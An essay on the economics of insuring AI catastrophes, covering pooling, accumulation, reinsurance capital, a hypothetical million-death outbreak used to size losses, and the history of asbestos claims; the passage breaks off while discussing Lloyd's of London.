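# Why catastrophic and existential AI losses may be uninsurable

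## How insurance pays claims, and which risks it can bear

Insurance is a contract in which an insurer agrees to bear a policyholder's possible loss in return for an advance payment. Merchants have insured ships since the fourteenth century, and in the last few years insurers have begun to sell cover against artificial intelligence (AI) failures. Some AI policy proposals would require frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, to insure the harm that their systems may do to other people, so that a developer with a more dangerous system pays more and has a reason to make it safer.

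An AI catastrophe could cost more than all the world's insurers can pay. It could bankrupt the developer responsible long before the victims were paid. At the extreme, it could cause human extinction, leaving nobody to pay claims or receive payment. People who study insurance call such risks uninsurable, but they don't all mean the same thing by the word. The meaning matters a good deal to whether insurance can make developers bear the cost of the risks they create.

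### Premiums, pools and capital

The policyholder pays a premium. *Insurability in Microinsurance Markets* (Biener and Eling, 2012) divides it into the expected loss, a margin for years when losses are high by chance, a margin for the chance that the insurer has misjudged the odds, and the insurer's expenses.

Suppose that 10,000 firms each buy a policy that pays $1 million, and that each firm has a 1 per cent chance of suffering the loss in the coming year, independently of the others. The insurer should expect 100 claims, or $100 million, so each firm must pay $10,000 before any margin or expenses. The number of claims will vary from year to year. Its standard deviation, the typical distance from the expected 100, is the square root of 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.99, or about 10 claims, and more than 130 claims would come in fewer than one year in 500. An insurer that collects $100 million in premiums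 and holds another $30 million can therefore pay every claim in all but those years. The extra $30 million is capital, which is the owners' money. It covers claims that exceed premiums, so the owners bear that loss.

Pooling makes the firms' combined loss more predictable without making any firm safer. The standard deviation of the loss is ten times the expected value for a single firm, but a tenth of the expected value for all 10,000 together. This follows from the law of large numbers, by which the average loss varies less as a pool takes in more independent risks. *Some Thoughts on Uncertainty, the Transfer of Knowledge and Insurability* (Berliner, 1984) calls it a pseudo-paradox that a company in the business of accepting uncertainties usually grows more stable as it accepts more of them. The practice is very old, and the paper cites a Talmudic account of donkey drivers who insured one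 another on caravan.

Suppose instead that all 10,000 firms run the same AI model, and there is a 1 per cent chance each year that a fault in it costs every one of them $1 million. The insurer then pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and owes $10 billion in the other. The expected loss is still $100 million a year, or $10,000 per firm. But to pay every claim in the bad year, the insurer needs $9.9 billion of capital on top of the premiums, 330 times the earlier $30 million.

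Investors who might lose their money want a return on it. If they ask for an average profit of 10 per cent a year on what they put at risk, the independent policies cost about $10,270 each and the policies with the shared cause cost $100,000 each, leaving expenses aside. The shared-cause policies bring in $1 billion in premiums. Of that, $100 million covers the expected loss, and $900 million is the return on the $9 billion that investors must supply to cover the rest of the possible loss. Few firms would pay $100,000 a year to be rid of a 1 per cent chance of losing $1 million.

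Insurers call it accumulation when many policies produce claims at once because of a shared cause. AI is prone to accumulation because three companies supply the underlying models for more than 80 per cent of deployments (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, 2026). A defect in one company's model could therefore affect thousands of policyholders at once.

Accumulation can also go unnoticed for a long time. Suppose nine tenths of the risk in the example comes from the firms' own separate mishaps and one tenth from the shared model, so that the shared fault has a 1 in 1,000 chance of occurring each year. Berliner describes an insurer that fixes a probability of ruin and then sells as much cover as that probability allows. An insurer that accepts ruin once in 500 years could stay within that limit here with the same $30 million. Its accounts would look like those of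 a healthy pool, possibly for centuries, until the shared fault occurred and left nearly $9.9 billion of claims unpaid.

An insurer can also run out of money by misjudging the odds. If each firm's true chance of loss is 1.5 per cent, the insurer should expect 150 claims, more than its premiums and capital can pay. Selling more policies at the old price increases the expected loss, because every policy carries the same error and pooling cannot average it out. This risk is small for a car insurer with decades of records, but large for an insurer of AI systems, which has few records and covers a technology that keeps changing.

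### Reinsurance, limits and exclusions

An insurer with too much exposure to one cause can pass part of it to a reinsurer. Cutler and Zeckhauser's *Reinsurance for Catastrophes and Cataclysms* calls reinsurance "insurance for insurers". The insurer in the example might keep $1 billion of its $10 billion exposure and pay reinsurers to take the rest. A reinsurer can bear this risk more cheaply because it also covers unrelated ones, such as hurricanes in Florida and earthquakes in Japan. Those disasters will probably not happen in the same year as losses from a faulty AI model, so the same capital can back several contracts.

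Berliner points out that a risk can be spread only so far, because a limited number of companies can share it and each further transfer costs money until the cost exceeds the gain. A loss that affects everything a reinsurer covers is a worse obstacle. The Geneva Association (2025), the insurance industry's international research body, warns that losses from generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code) can spread very quickly among policyholders and may hit many kinds of insurance at once. A reinsurer that believed it had diversified across cyber, liability and property cover might find that all three were exposed to the same risk.

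A policy limit, such as the $1 million in the example, is the most an insurer will pay under a policy, whatever the size of the loss. Limits let an insurer sell some cover for a risk whose full size is unknown. They cap each customer's claim but do much less to contain the insurer's total payout, since 10,000 policies with $1 million limits could still require it to pay $10 billion.

An exclusion removes a named cause or type of loss from a policy, and several insurers have started to write exclusions for AI. If a policy neither names nor excludes AI, the insurer may owe claims for which it never calculated a premium, which insurers call silent cover. If the policy excludes the loss, the insurer does not have to pay, and the loss stays with the policyholder or with whoever the policyholder has injured.

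### Sizes of loss, and a price for deaths

Insurers call a loss a catastrophe when it reaches roughly hundreds of millions of dollars. A higher threshold is more useful for AI, so "catastrophic loss" here means a loss of billions of dollars or more from one event or one common cause.

Societal-scale losses are catastrophic losses too large for private insurers to absorb. The threshold is roughly above the tens of billions of dollars for one insured cause. Cristian Trout and colleagues estimate that losses in the low tens of billions would strain private insurers without exceeding their capacity, and that governments would have to supply most of the money for anything larger. Their examples of societal-scale losses include the collapse of critical infrastructure and attacks with biological or nuclear weapons. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells AI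 insurance, so his estimate of what private insurers can carry is unlikely to be too low. The threshold applies to what insurers owe, and the damage to the whole economy can be many times larger.

An existential loss is human extinction or the permanent collapse of civilisation.

Economists put deaths and property damage on the same scale by using the value of a statistical life. This is the amount people would pay for small reductions in their risk of dying, divided by the number of deaths those reductions would prevent on average. Suppose that 100,000 people would each pay $100 to lower their own risk of death this year by 1 in 100,000. Together they would pay $10 million to prevent an average of one death, so the value of a statistical life in that group is $10 million. American federal agencies use figures of roughly this size when they weigh the costs and benefits of safety rules.

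The $10 million figure describes how people trade money against small risks. Nobody would agree to die for that amount, and courts usually calculate damages for a death in other ways. But it gives a sense of scale. If the law held a developer liable at that rate, an accident that killed 5,000 people would cost $50 billion, a societal-scale loss even before counting property damage.

### Berliner's nine criteria

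Size is one of several things that can make a risk hard to insure. Baruch Berliner, who worked at the Swiss Reinsurance Company in Zurich, listed nine conditions for insurability in his 1982 book *Limits of Insurability of Risks*, and other writers have since applied them to terrorism, climate and cyber risk. The first five are actuarial, the next two concern the market, and the last two concern society.

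1. Losses occur at random. They strike independently of one another, and the insurer can estimate how likely they are.
2. The insurer can survive the maximum possible loss from one event.
3. The average loss per event is moderate.
4. Losses are frequent, so that the insurer can learn from them. Biener and Eling replace this with a different condition, a large number of insured risks, partly because the cost of handling very frequent claims can make a policy poor value.
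5. The policyholder does not know too much more than the insurer. The dangers are moral hazard (people take less care once they have cover) and adverse selection (the riskiest customers are the keenest to buy, and the insurer cannot tell which ones they are).
6. The premium covers the insurer's costs, including the cost of capital, and customers can afford it.
7. The limits suit both sides: low enough to keep the insurer solvent, high enough to make the policy worth having.
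8. The cover is consistent with public policy. A policy that gave people an incentive to commit crimes would fail, and Eling, Jia and Wang, in *Insights*, raise the concern that insurance could enable reckless use of AI.
9. The law permits the cover and is stable enough for the insurer to know what it has promised.

The two versions of the fourth condition give different results for AI. Businesses run AI systems in very large numbers, so the pool is large. But no societal-scale AI loss is on record, so Berliner's own condition fails completely for losses of that size.

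Car accidents pass all nine. A chatbot's wrong answer to a customer mostly passes, and a societal-scale AI loss fails on nearly every line.

| Criterion | Car accident | Chatbot's wrong answer | Societal-scale AI loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, independent losses | Yes | Mostly, unless a fault in a shared model causes it | No: one cause, many claims |
| Survivable maximum loss | Yes | Yes, with a policy limit | No |
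| Moderate average loss | Yes | Usually; a medical error can be severe | No |
| Frequent losses | Yes, with decades of records | Yes, but with little claims data | No case on record |
| Information shared fairly evenly | Largely | Partly: the models are proprietary | Poorly |
| Adequate, affordable premium | Yes | Yes for many firms; small ones may struggle | No |
| Acceptable limits | Yes | Often low | No: a small fraction of the loss |
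| Consistent with public policy | Yes | Yes, without deliberate misuse | Open to dispute |
| Permitted by stable law | Yes | Permitted, but liability law is unsettled | Unsettled |

The gap between the last two columns also appears in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which condenses Berliner's list to six criteria and applies them to eight AI risks. Hallucination, in which a model confidently states something false, meets all six. The failure of one model on which many businesses depend violates three, because the losses are not independent, their maximum has no clear bound, and a premium large enough for the worst case would exceed what customers would plausibly pay, as with the $100,000 policy above. The paper adds that an insurer can tie a reinsurance contract to the occurrence and measured strength of an outside event such as a hurricane, but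 a bad model update has no such outside trigger and no obvious scale of severity.

The Geneva Association rates generative AI as a whole less favourably. Its summary report, *Gen AI Risks for Businesses* (Jia, Eling and Wang, 2025), identifies the maximum loss, the average loss and the imbalance of information as the most serious problems. The assessments differ partly because Leung and colleagues take one type of failure at a time, whereas the association rates everything that generative AI might do, including medical systems that could harm many patients. The association calls its own ratings inherently subjective. The favourable verdict on hallucination also relies on several insurers quoting a price for it. None of the AI insurance products that Leung and colleagues examined has a published record of how its claims developed, so nobody outside the insurers can check whether those prices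 are right.

The same kind of AI error can cause either an independent loss or an accumulation of related losses. If a chatbot invents a refund policy for one airline, the insurer has an ordinary independent claim, but if a model update causes the same error at every airline using the model, an insurer that covers several of them has an accumulation. Whether hallucination is insurable therefore depends partly on what else the insurer has sold, and to whom.

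Martin Eling of the University of St. Gallen, who contributed to the Geneva Association's work, makes a similar distinction in a separate study, *Understanding AI risk*. According to a summary in Homeland Security Newswire, *Why AI Risks Are Harder to Insure Than Traditional Cyber Risks*, operational errors with clear causes and limited losses look manageable, as do certain liability claims and AI-enabled cyber incidents. Failures that affect many organisations at once, losses with unclear responsibility and extreme scenarios with little history are much harder to insure. Eling found that reported incidents and lawsuits grew by 29.7 to 62.2 per cent a year across four databases. He warns against treating these growth rates as estimates of loss, since they also reflect wider use of AI and changes in what the databases collect.

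Jia and colleagues advise insurers to begin with small trial policies and improve the terms as claims arrive, as insurers did with cyber risk. Trout and colleagues think this will not work for frontier AI. They write that the length of the tasks AI agents can complete without help doubles about every four months, so a model of past claims will always lag behind the systems in use. They want insurers to test those systems directly. The gradual approach seems reasonable for chatbot errors, because claims come in quickly and policy limits cap the cost of each mistake. It offers little for societal-scale losses, because an insurer that settles ten thousand refund disputes learns hardly anything about the chance of an AI-assisted biological attack.

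### Three meanings of "uninsurable"

Sometimes "uninsurable" means only that no insurer offers cover at the time, which new data, clearer law or a bolder competitor can change. The lack of cover is also easy to overstate. Leung and colleagues call exclusion "a market response, not an insurability finding", and they find that some insurers cover many of the risks that others exclude.

"Uninsurable" can also mean that the price is more than buyers will pay. The policies with the shared cause are uninsurable in this sense. An insurer with enough capital could sell them at $100,000 and survive the bad year, but it would find few customers. Cheaper capital or a subsidy could help, as could a law that requires firms to buy insurance or a government agreement to pay the part of the loss above some threshold.

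The last meaning of "uninsurable" is that no payment is possible, either because the money doesn't exist or because nobody is left to pay or receive it. Raising the premium would not change that. Trout and colleagues concede that "no institution can insure extinction risks", but they suggest that cover for risks correlated with extinction may help to control them, which is a claim about prevention rather than compensation.

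Insurability is better treated as a matter of degree: how much of a loss insurers can cover at a price that buyers will pay and that keeps the insurers solvent. Arguments can go wrong when they switch between meanings of the term. For example, insurers' refusal to cover an AI catastrophe in 2026 does not show that nobody could ever pay for one. Insurers do sell AI policies, but these may cover very little of a catastrophe. If a developer's policy covered a $1 trillion disaster but had a $50 million limit, the insurer would pay 0.005 per cent of the loss.

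## A trillion-dollar AI catastrophe and the capital of the world's insurers

The $50 million limit is one insurer's choice, and an insurer willing to take more risk could offer a higher one. The amount insurers could pay together depends on how much capital they hold and how much of it they would risk on losses from a single cause.

### Counting the money

Insurers pass their largest risks to reinsurers. The broker Aon counted a record $790 billion of reinsurance capital worldwide at 31 March 2026, according to Risk & Insurance's *Reinsurance Buyers Gain Pricing Power as Global Capital Hits Record $790 Billion* (2026). Gallagher, another broker, counted $648 billion at the end of 2025. The rating agency AM Best and the broker Guy Carpenter counted $663 billion for the same date, as Mixides reports in *Dedicated reinsurance capital expected to hit record $705bn in 2026* (2026).

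Each total combines reinsurers' own capital with third-party capital, which outside investors such as pension funds put directly behind insurance risks.

| Estimate | Date | Reinsurers' own capital | Third-party capital | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aon | 31 March 2026 | $649bn | $141bn | $790bn |
| AM Best and Guy Carpenter | End of 2025 | $540bn | $123bn | $663bn |
| Gallagher | End of 2025 | $513bn | $135bn | $648bn |

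The different dates explain very little of the gap, because Aon's total rose by only about $5 billion in the first quarter of 2026. The third-party figures are also fairly close. Nearly all of the gap is in reinsurers' own capital, where Aon's figure is more than $100 billion higher than the others. This is most likely because the estimates define capital differently. Aon counts the equity of global reinsurers, and many of the largest also sell ordinary insurance. The other two estimates cover "dedicated" capital, the part that supports reinsurance.

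Ordinary insurers also hold capital. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, uses 2023 data to put the surplus (assets minus liabilities) of American property and casualty insurers at about $1.1 trillion. Property and casualty covers most insurance other than life and health. Adding Aon's $790 billion figure for reinsurers gives roughly $1.9 trillion. That sum counts some money twice, because reinsurance groups own ordinary insurers, and it omits most insurers in Europe and Asia. But the order of magnitude is right, and on paper the total would cover a $1 trillion loss.

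### Why one event cannot have all of it

The same capital also backs every other policy, and pooling risks lets insurers sell far more cover than they hold in capital. American property and casualty insurers collect about $0.9 trillion a year in premiums. Trout assumes that a premium averages 2 to 3 per cent of the cover it buys, and so estimates that these insurers have sold $30 trillion to $45 trillion of cover, or around 30 to 40 dollars for each dollar of surplus.

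If these insurers paid $1 trillion for an AI catastrophe, they would have $100 billion left to support all their policies on houses, cars and factories, and one ordinary year of disasters could make them insolvent. Insured losses from natural catastrophes came to $107 billion worldwide in 2025, according to S&P Global Ratings' *Global Reinsurers Keep Natural Catastrophe Exposure Under Control*, and American storms and the California wildfires accounted for about $90 billion. The 2025 total was below the previous decade's annual average of $127 billion.

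Reinsurers avoid this position by limiting in advance how much they can lose to one type of risk. S&P Global Ratings follows 20 reinsurers and estimates that natural catastrophes on a scale expected once in 250 years would cost them about 21 per cent of their capital. If the same proportion held for all $790 billion of reinsurance capital in Aon's estimate, reinsurers would lose about $166 billion in such a year to hurricanes, earthquakes and fires combined. A $1 trillion AI loss would be about six times that. It would be odd for reinsurers to risk as much on AI, which has hardly any claims history, as on all natural disasters together.

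Third-party capital is even less flexible. Catastrophe bonds account for more than $65 billion of it. Each bond pays only if a specified disaster happens, so money set aside for a Florida hurricane cannot pay claims for a failed AI model.

S&P Global Ratings thinks that reinsurers could withstand an insured loss of more than $300 billion across the industry. Over the long run, the 20 reinsurers bear about 20 per cent of catastrophe losses, so they would owe about $60 billion of a $300 billion loss. They expect profits of about $51 billion in 2026, after budgeting $21.5 billion for catastrophes. Together, these profits and the catastrophe budget come to about $73 billion, which would cover the $60 billion without drawing on the reinsurers' capital. The calculation assumes that investments perform as expected, which they may not do after an AI catastrophe.

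The most that a single company can insure is far lower, which Trout estimates at no more than $20 billion. The largest property and casualty policies he found, for airlines and nuclear operators among others, run to the low billions, and some companies hold several. Because he inferred the limit from policies that insurers have sold, it may partly reflect how much cover companies wanted rather than how much insurers would have provided.

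Trout and colleagues sometimes put the private market's limit for the whole catastrophe at $50 billion rather than in the low tens of billions. Even the higher figure is less than half of the $107 billion that insurers absorbed from disasters in 2025, but they had collected premiums for those disasters, which were many separate events. A $50 billion AI loss would come on top of them, from one cause that few insurers have priced. If S&P's $300 billion figure is right, the money for a loss of this size exists, but no insurer is willing to price it.

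### What the published scenarios measure

Trout and colleagues warn that an AI disaster with about $100 billion in direct damage could cost the United States several trillion dollars in lost output over five years. In their scenario, insurers rush to exclude AI from their policies, companies that won't deploy AI without cover stop using it, regulators clamp down, and investors pull out.

The paper bases its trillion-dollar figure on two analogies, not on a model of its own. One is with cyber-attack scenarios that the University of Cambridge's Centre for Risk Studies published in 2014 and, with Lloyd's of London, in 2015. The other is with the attacks of 11 September 2001, which the paper estimates cost about $150 billion in 2026 dollars, including $14 billion for loss of life and $42 billion for property. Most of the rest came from frightened consumers changing their behaviour. Insurers also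 withdrew terrorism cover, which made matters worse because bank loans required it. Aircraft stayed on the ground and large construction projects stopped.

The 2001 attacks are good evidence that a catastrophe can cost more than its direct damage, but weak evidence that an AI catastrophe could cost trillions. Their total cost was about 2.7 times the direct loss. At that ratio, $100 billion of direct damage would lead to a total of about $270 billion, and reaching $3 trillion would take a multiplier of 30. Trout and colleagues argue that the cost in 2001 could have been considerably higher without federal intervention, and that the American economy now depends heavily on AI investment. These points make a larger multiplier plausible but don't establish its size. *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that some people in the industry consider the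 warnings overblown and part of a campaign to sell AI insurance.

Lloyd's, the London insurance market, has published scenarios that do come from a model, again with the Cambridge centre, though none is specifically about AI. Lloyd's (2023) put the loss from a hypothetical cyber attack on a major payments system at $3.5 trillion worldwide over five years. An AI-assisted attack could plausibly do similar damage, since the economic effect of a payments failure doesn't depend much on who or what wrote the malicious code.

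Lloyd's' *Research methodology* starts from a forecast of gross domestic product (GDP) and estimates how far output would fall below it at three levels of severity, each with its own probability. For the cyber attack, the losses range from $2.2 trillion at the mildest level to $16 trillion at the worst, and the probabilities are 3.32, 0.50 and 0.12 per cent. The $3.5 trillion is the probability-weighted average of the three losses if an attack occurs. Multiplying it by the combined probability of 3.94 per cent gives an expected loss of about $140 billion. The period this covers is unclear. Lloyd's describes the probabilities as applying to the next five years, but it also labels the 3.32 per cent event "1 in 30-year" and treats "expected loss" as another name for average annual loss.

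The same method gives $5.2 trillion for a Lloyd's (2024) scenario in which a key industry collapses and a long stagnation follows. It gives $13.6 trillion, with a range of $7.3 trillion to $41.7 trillion, for a human pandemic in another Lloyd's (2024) scenario.

These are losses of output, and insurers would owe only a small part of them. Lloyd's puts worldwide cyber premiums at just over $9 billion for 2022. If premiums were 2 to 3 per cent of total cover, as Trout assumes for American insurance generally, the world's cyber policies would have had combined limits of $300 billion to $450 billion. Even if insurers had paid the full limit on every policy, they would have covered about a tenth of the $3.5 trillion.

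Estimates of a catastrophe's cost depend heavily on which losses they include. Trout and colleagues put the cost of COVID-19 to the United States alone at about $20 trillion in 2026 dollars. They based this figure on work that the economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers published in October 2020, when much of the cost was still a forecast. It exceeds the $13.6 trillion in the Lloyd's scenario for the entire world, mainly because Lloyd's counts only lost GDP. Cutler and Summers also assign a dollar value to death and illness, which make up over $10 trillion of their total.

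### One million deaths

Suppose someone uses a frontier model to help make a pathogen, then releases the pathogen and causes an outbreak that kills one million Americans. At $10 million per statistical life, the deaths amount to a loss of $10 trillion. Lost output adds $3 trillion, bringing the economic loss to $13 trillion. A developer that bore the whole cost of the risk would have to weigh this loss.

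The legally recoverable loss, which is what courts would order someone to pay, is smaller. American courts rarely let a business recover lost revenue when it has suffered no injury or physical damage of its own, so most of the $3 trillion would not be recoverable. Courts also don't award the value of a statistical life. Trout and colleagues think current wrongful-death suits over AI could settle for millions or tens of millions of dollars each, but those suits involve young victims and rich defendants. At an average award of $3 million, a million deaths would produce $3 trillion in damages.

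Even that assumes courts would hold the developer liable for every death. The families would have to show that the model made a real difference to the attack, and the developer would blame the attacker. Causation would be even harder to prove if the harm came from many AI systems interacting, and Trout thinks developers would probably escape liability for various such harms. If the families established liability for only one death in ten, the recoverable loss would be $300 billion.

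The insured loss is what insurers have contracted to pay. Even if the developer held the full $20 billion of liability cover that Trout thinks possible, it would probably not collect all of it. He expects existing policies to exclude war-like acts, nuclear and radiological harm, and the failure of critical infrastructure. They also limit the payout for each claim. In his example, a company with a limit of $5 million per claim suffers a data breach that affects 100,000 customers and leads to fifty lawsuits. The insurer owes only $5 million in total, because the lawsuits all arise from one wrongful act. An insurer could treat a million deaths from one failed safeguard the same way.

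Life insurers would also owe money, whoever was at fault. If half the victims had life policies worth $150,000 on average (both numbers are guesses), life insurers would pay $75 billion. The insured loss would then be $95 billion, excluding claims from businesses that had to close.

| Measure | What it includes here | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Economic loss | Deaths at $10 million each, plus $3 trillion of lost output | $13 trillion |
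| Legally recoverable loss | Deaths at $3 million each, with the developer liable for all of them | $3 trillion |
| Insured loss | $20 billion of liability cover, plus $75 billion of life insurance | $95 billion |

Insurers would pay $95 billion, less than 1 per cent of the economic loss, because they had promised so little cover. The industry as a whole would probably survive, since its natural catastrophe losses in 2025 were larger. Liability cover would pay victims' families $20,000 per death, and anything more would have to come from the developer's own assets or from the government.

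The world's insurance capital would be the binding limit only if developers had to insure their full liability. At $3 million a death, the $20 billion of cover would run out at fewer than 7,000 deaths. The $166 billion that reinsurers might lose in a terrible year for natural disasters would run out at about 55,000. Even the entire $1.9 trillion, with nothing held back for any other policyholder, would run out before 650,000 deaths.

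### Could investors supply the rest?

Insurance capital is small compared with the world's stock and bond markets, which are worth well over $100 trillion. A $1 trillion loss spread across all of them would lower their value by less than 1 per cent, about as much as they lose on an ordinary bad day. So perhaps insurers hold only as much capital as demand for cover has required so far, and more demand would attract more capital.

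Recent reinsurance data support this. Demand for reinsurance rose by more than 10 per cent in the period to mid-2026, according to Risk & Insurance, and insurers in Florida alone bought an estimated $5 billion to $7 billion of extra cover. Even so, American insurers paid 15 to 25 per cent less for property catastrophe reinsurance, after adjusting for risk, because sellers were competing to deploy their capital. Investors bought $17.1 billion of new catastrophe bonds in the first half of the year, more than the $10.4 billion that matured.

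But Florida hurricanes are among the most familiar catastrophes. Insurers have decades of storm records and detailed models, and they know where the houses are. Cyber risk is a closer comparison for AI, and Trout and colleagues estimate that catastrophe bonds supply only about 0.5 per cent of cyber cover. They point out that someone must still assess the risk before investors can price it, and that AI developers know far more about their systems than investors do.

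These bonds are also expensive because investors deposit the full amount in advance. Cover of $1 trillion would need close to $1 trillion in a trust, about 15 times the size of the catastrophe bond market. On the same terms as the shared-model policies earlier (a 1 per cent yearly chance of loss and a 10 per cent return), the cover would cost $100 billion a year. Investors who hold the risk as a small part of a large portfolio might accept a lower return. At 2 per cent, the cover would cost about $29 billion a year, still about three times what the world paid for cyber insurance in 2022. Investors would accept so little only if they thought that an AI catastrophe would not damage their other investments, which is doubtful.

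Reinsurers also don't automatically use the capital they build up to cover catastrophes. AM Best expects dedicated capital to grow by about 6 per cent in 2026, to $705 billion, mostly from profits that existing reinsurers retain. Mixides reports that they may use it to buy other companies, expand elsewhere or pay shareholders. S&P Global Ratings expects their appetite for catastrophe risk to weaken in 2027 because prices have fallen. That appetite should recover when prices rise, so a buyer willing to pay enough could probably find much more than $20 billion. In earlier cycles, high prices attracted new reinsurers, but money that arrives after a catastrophe backs new policies and doesn't pay the claims already due.

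So the reply is right that no fixed ceiling exists, and the problem becomes one of price and time. Trout and colleagues think that companies could buy billions of dollars of cover for AI agents by 2030 if insurers cooperate, up from limits in the tens of millions now. Even after that roughly hundredfold increase in four years, a $1 trillion loss would be several hundred times larger than the cover available.

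## Asbestos: decades of claims that insurers had not priced

Insurers have already paid for a catastrophe that few of them foresaw when they sold the policies. For much of the twentieth century, builders and shipyards used asbestos, a fibrous mineral that resists heat. Workers who inhaled the fibres could develop asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs, or mesothelioma, a deadly cancer with no other known cause. Symptoms take about 40 years to appear. *Asbestos Litigation* (2005), a report by the American research organisation RAND, says that the dangers were known well before the Second World War, but that many manufacturers neither warned their workers nor protected them adequately.

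The manufacturers held general liability policies, which cover a business for injuries it may cause to other people. A typical policy from the early 1970s required the insurer to pay "all sums" that the manufacturer owed in damages for bodily injury that occurred during the policy period. Under this kind of policy, which insurers call an occurrence policy, the victim could sue at any time afterwards, so a policy sold in 1962 could still produce claims in 2002.

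Liability of this kind is called long-tail because claims arrive years or decades after the insurer sells the policy. Insurers didn't allow for hundreds of thousands of asbestos claims when they priced the old policies, so much of the cover was silent, as some cover for AI is now.

### Which year's policy pays?

In 1973 a federal appeals court ruled that each manufacturer whose asbestos had contributed to a worker's disease owed the full damages. Lawsuits multiplied, and manufacturers asked their insurers to pay. Keene Corporation, which had made asbestos insulation from 1948 to 1972, faced more than 6,000 suits by 1981. Four insurers had covered it since 1961, under policies with essentially the same wording. Each either refused to pay or accepted only part of the cost.

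The insurers and Keene disagreed about when the injury happened. Three of the insurers argued that it happened only when the disease became apparent. The fourth, Hartford, argued that it happened as the worker inhaled the fibres, and that insurers should share the cost according to the years of exposure each had covered. Keene argued that every stage of the disease counted as injury.

Suppose a worker inhales asbestos from 1960 to 1969, falls ill in 1985 and wins $100,000 from the manufacturer. The manufacturer had no insurance before 1965, then bought policies from insurer A for 1965 to 1969 and from insurer B for 1970 to 1976. It could not find asbestos cover after that. If the policy limits are high enough, the three rules divide the cost as follows.

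| When the injury happens | Insurers pay | Manufacturer pays |
|---|---|---|
| When the disease appears | Nothing | $100,000 |
| During exposure, with costs shared by year | $50,000, all from A | $50,000 |
| At every stage, with each insurer liable in full | $100,000, shared by A and B | Nothing |

In *Keene Corporation v. Insurance Company of North America* (1981), the D.C. Circuit held that Keene could choose any policy in force between a victim's first exposure and diagnosis, and that insurer had to pay in full, up to the policy limit. The insurer could then seek contributions from the other insurers. Keene could not combine the limits of several policies for one victim, but it could choose a different policy for the next, so it could draw on nearly two decades of cover.

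The court reasoned that a company buys liability insurance for certainty. Insurers stopped selling adequate asbestos cover around 1976, once the danger was widely known. If only the appearance of disease triggered coverage, they could keep the premiums and escape most of the claims by withdrawing before workers fell ill. Judge Patricia Wald thought that Keene should bear a share for the years when it had no insurance. The majority disagreed but did not think her view unreasonable.

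Other courts read similar policies differently. The lower court in Keene's case had adopted Hartford's rule, and a federal court in Massachusetts had decided that only the appearance of disease counted. The First Circuit (1982) then reviewed the Massachusetts ruling. Layton's *Manifestation* points out that the leading cases had essentially the same facts and issues. Even an insurer that could predict exactly how many workers would fall ill might therefore not have known how much it owed.

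### Estimates that kept rising

By the end of 2002, about 730,000 people had filed asbestos claims in the United States, according to RAND, and defendants and insurers had spent about $70 billion on them. About $30 billion reached the claimants, and the rest went to legal costs on both sides. By RAND's breakdown, American insurers paid about $22 billion of the $54 billion spent through 2000, foreign insurers paid $8 billion to $12 billion, and defendants paid $20 billion to $24 billion. At least 73 defendants had filed for bankruptcy by mid-2004.

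In 1997, AM Best estimated that asbestos would eventually cost American property and casualty insurers $40 billion after reinsurance. Insurance Journal's *A.M. Best Foresees Asbestos, Environmental Losses* (2001) reported an increase to $65 billion. Claims Journal's *A.M. Best Raises U.S. Asbestos Losses Estimate to $85B* (2012) reported the rise to $85 billion, and Carrier Management (2016) reported an estimate of $100 billion. As insurers' own forecasts rose, they had to add to their reserves, the money they set aside for claims they expect to pay.

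The estimate has since stayed at $100 billion, though claims continue to arrive. AM Best's *Asbestos & Environmental Reserves Continue on a Steady Decline* (2025) reports that insurers recorded another $1.5 billion of asbestos losses in 2024, the most in five years. The consulting firm Milliman, in *AI-powered asbestos defense could unlock $1 billion or more in annual savings* (2026), finds that defending claims often costs at least as much as paying them.

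RAND found that a 1982 projection of mesothelioma cases was very close to the number recorded in later years, so poor medical forecasting doesn't explain the rising estimates. Forecasters were much worse at predicting who would sue. By the late 1990s, people without cancer were filing more than 90 per cent of new claims, and many of them had no symptoms that affected their daily lives. In many states, the time limit for suing started once a scan showed scarring, which gave people a reason to file early. Claims also spread to industries such as textiles, paper and food, where workers had not usually handled asbestos themselves. RAND counted at least 8,400 defendants.

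### Johns-Manville and its trust

Johns-Manville, the largest American producer of asbestos products, filed for bankruptcy in 1982, when it could still pay its debts, because it expected far more claims. The court approved a plan that moved all present and future asbestos claims to a trust and barred victims from suing the reorganised company. The trust's funding included insurance money, bonds and 80 per cent of the company's shares. Old shareholders received one new share for every eight they had held, according to the Los Angeles Times' *After 6 Years, Manville Begins a New Chapter*.

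The plan assumed that the trust would receive 83,000 to 100,000 claims over its lifetime and have enough money to pay them all in full. Mark Lederer, the trust's chief financial officer, told a Senate committee in *Recent Developments in Assessing Future Asbestos Claims Under the FAIR Act* (2005) that the trust received more than 100,000 claims in its first year, suspended most payments in 1990, and resumed them in 1995 at 10 per cent of each claim's value. It cut the rate to 5 per cent in 2001, and by September 2005 it had received more than 690,000 claims.

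At 5 per cent, a mesothelioma victim whose claim the trust valued at $350,000 would receive $17,500. Victims could seek more money from other companies, and each new bankruptcy gave their lawyers a reason to find more defendants. The trust has since revised its rate, and *Quick Facts About Johns Manville*, a page on Asbestos.com, lists the current one as 5.1 per cent.

In 1983 Alexander Walker projected 45,000 claims against Manville through 2009, but he warned that the number could exceed 600,000 if people with only slight changes on their X-rays sued in large numbers. They did, and Manville's trust received about 573,000 claims from people without cancer. Lederer concluded that forecasters should give more weight to outcomes that seem extreme. That seems right, although an insurer that had priced for Walker's worst case in 1983 would probably have lost its customers to one that priced for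 his central estimate.

### Lloyd's and Equitas

Many of the claims reached the Lloyd's market in London. Its capital came from wealthy individuals called Names, who joined together in syndicates. Each Name had unlimited liability for their own share of the losses (Robey, 1996), so they could lose everything they owned in a bad enough year.

Each Lloyd's syndicate normally closed a year's accounts by paying the members of a later year to take over its unsettled claims. A Name who joined in the 1980s could therefore have to pay asbestos claims on policies that others had sold in the 1950s. By the early 1990s, claims over asbestos, pollution and other health hazards threatened to ruin thousands of Names.

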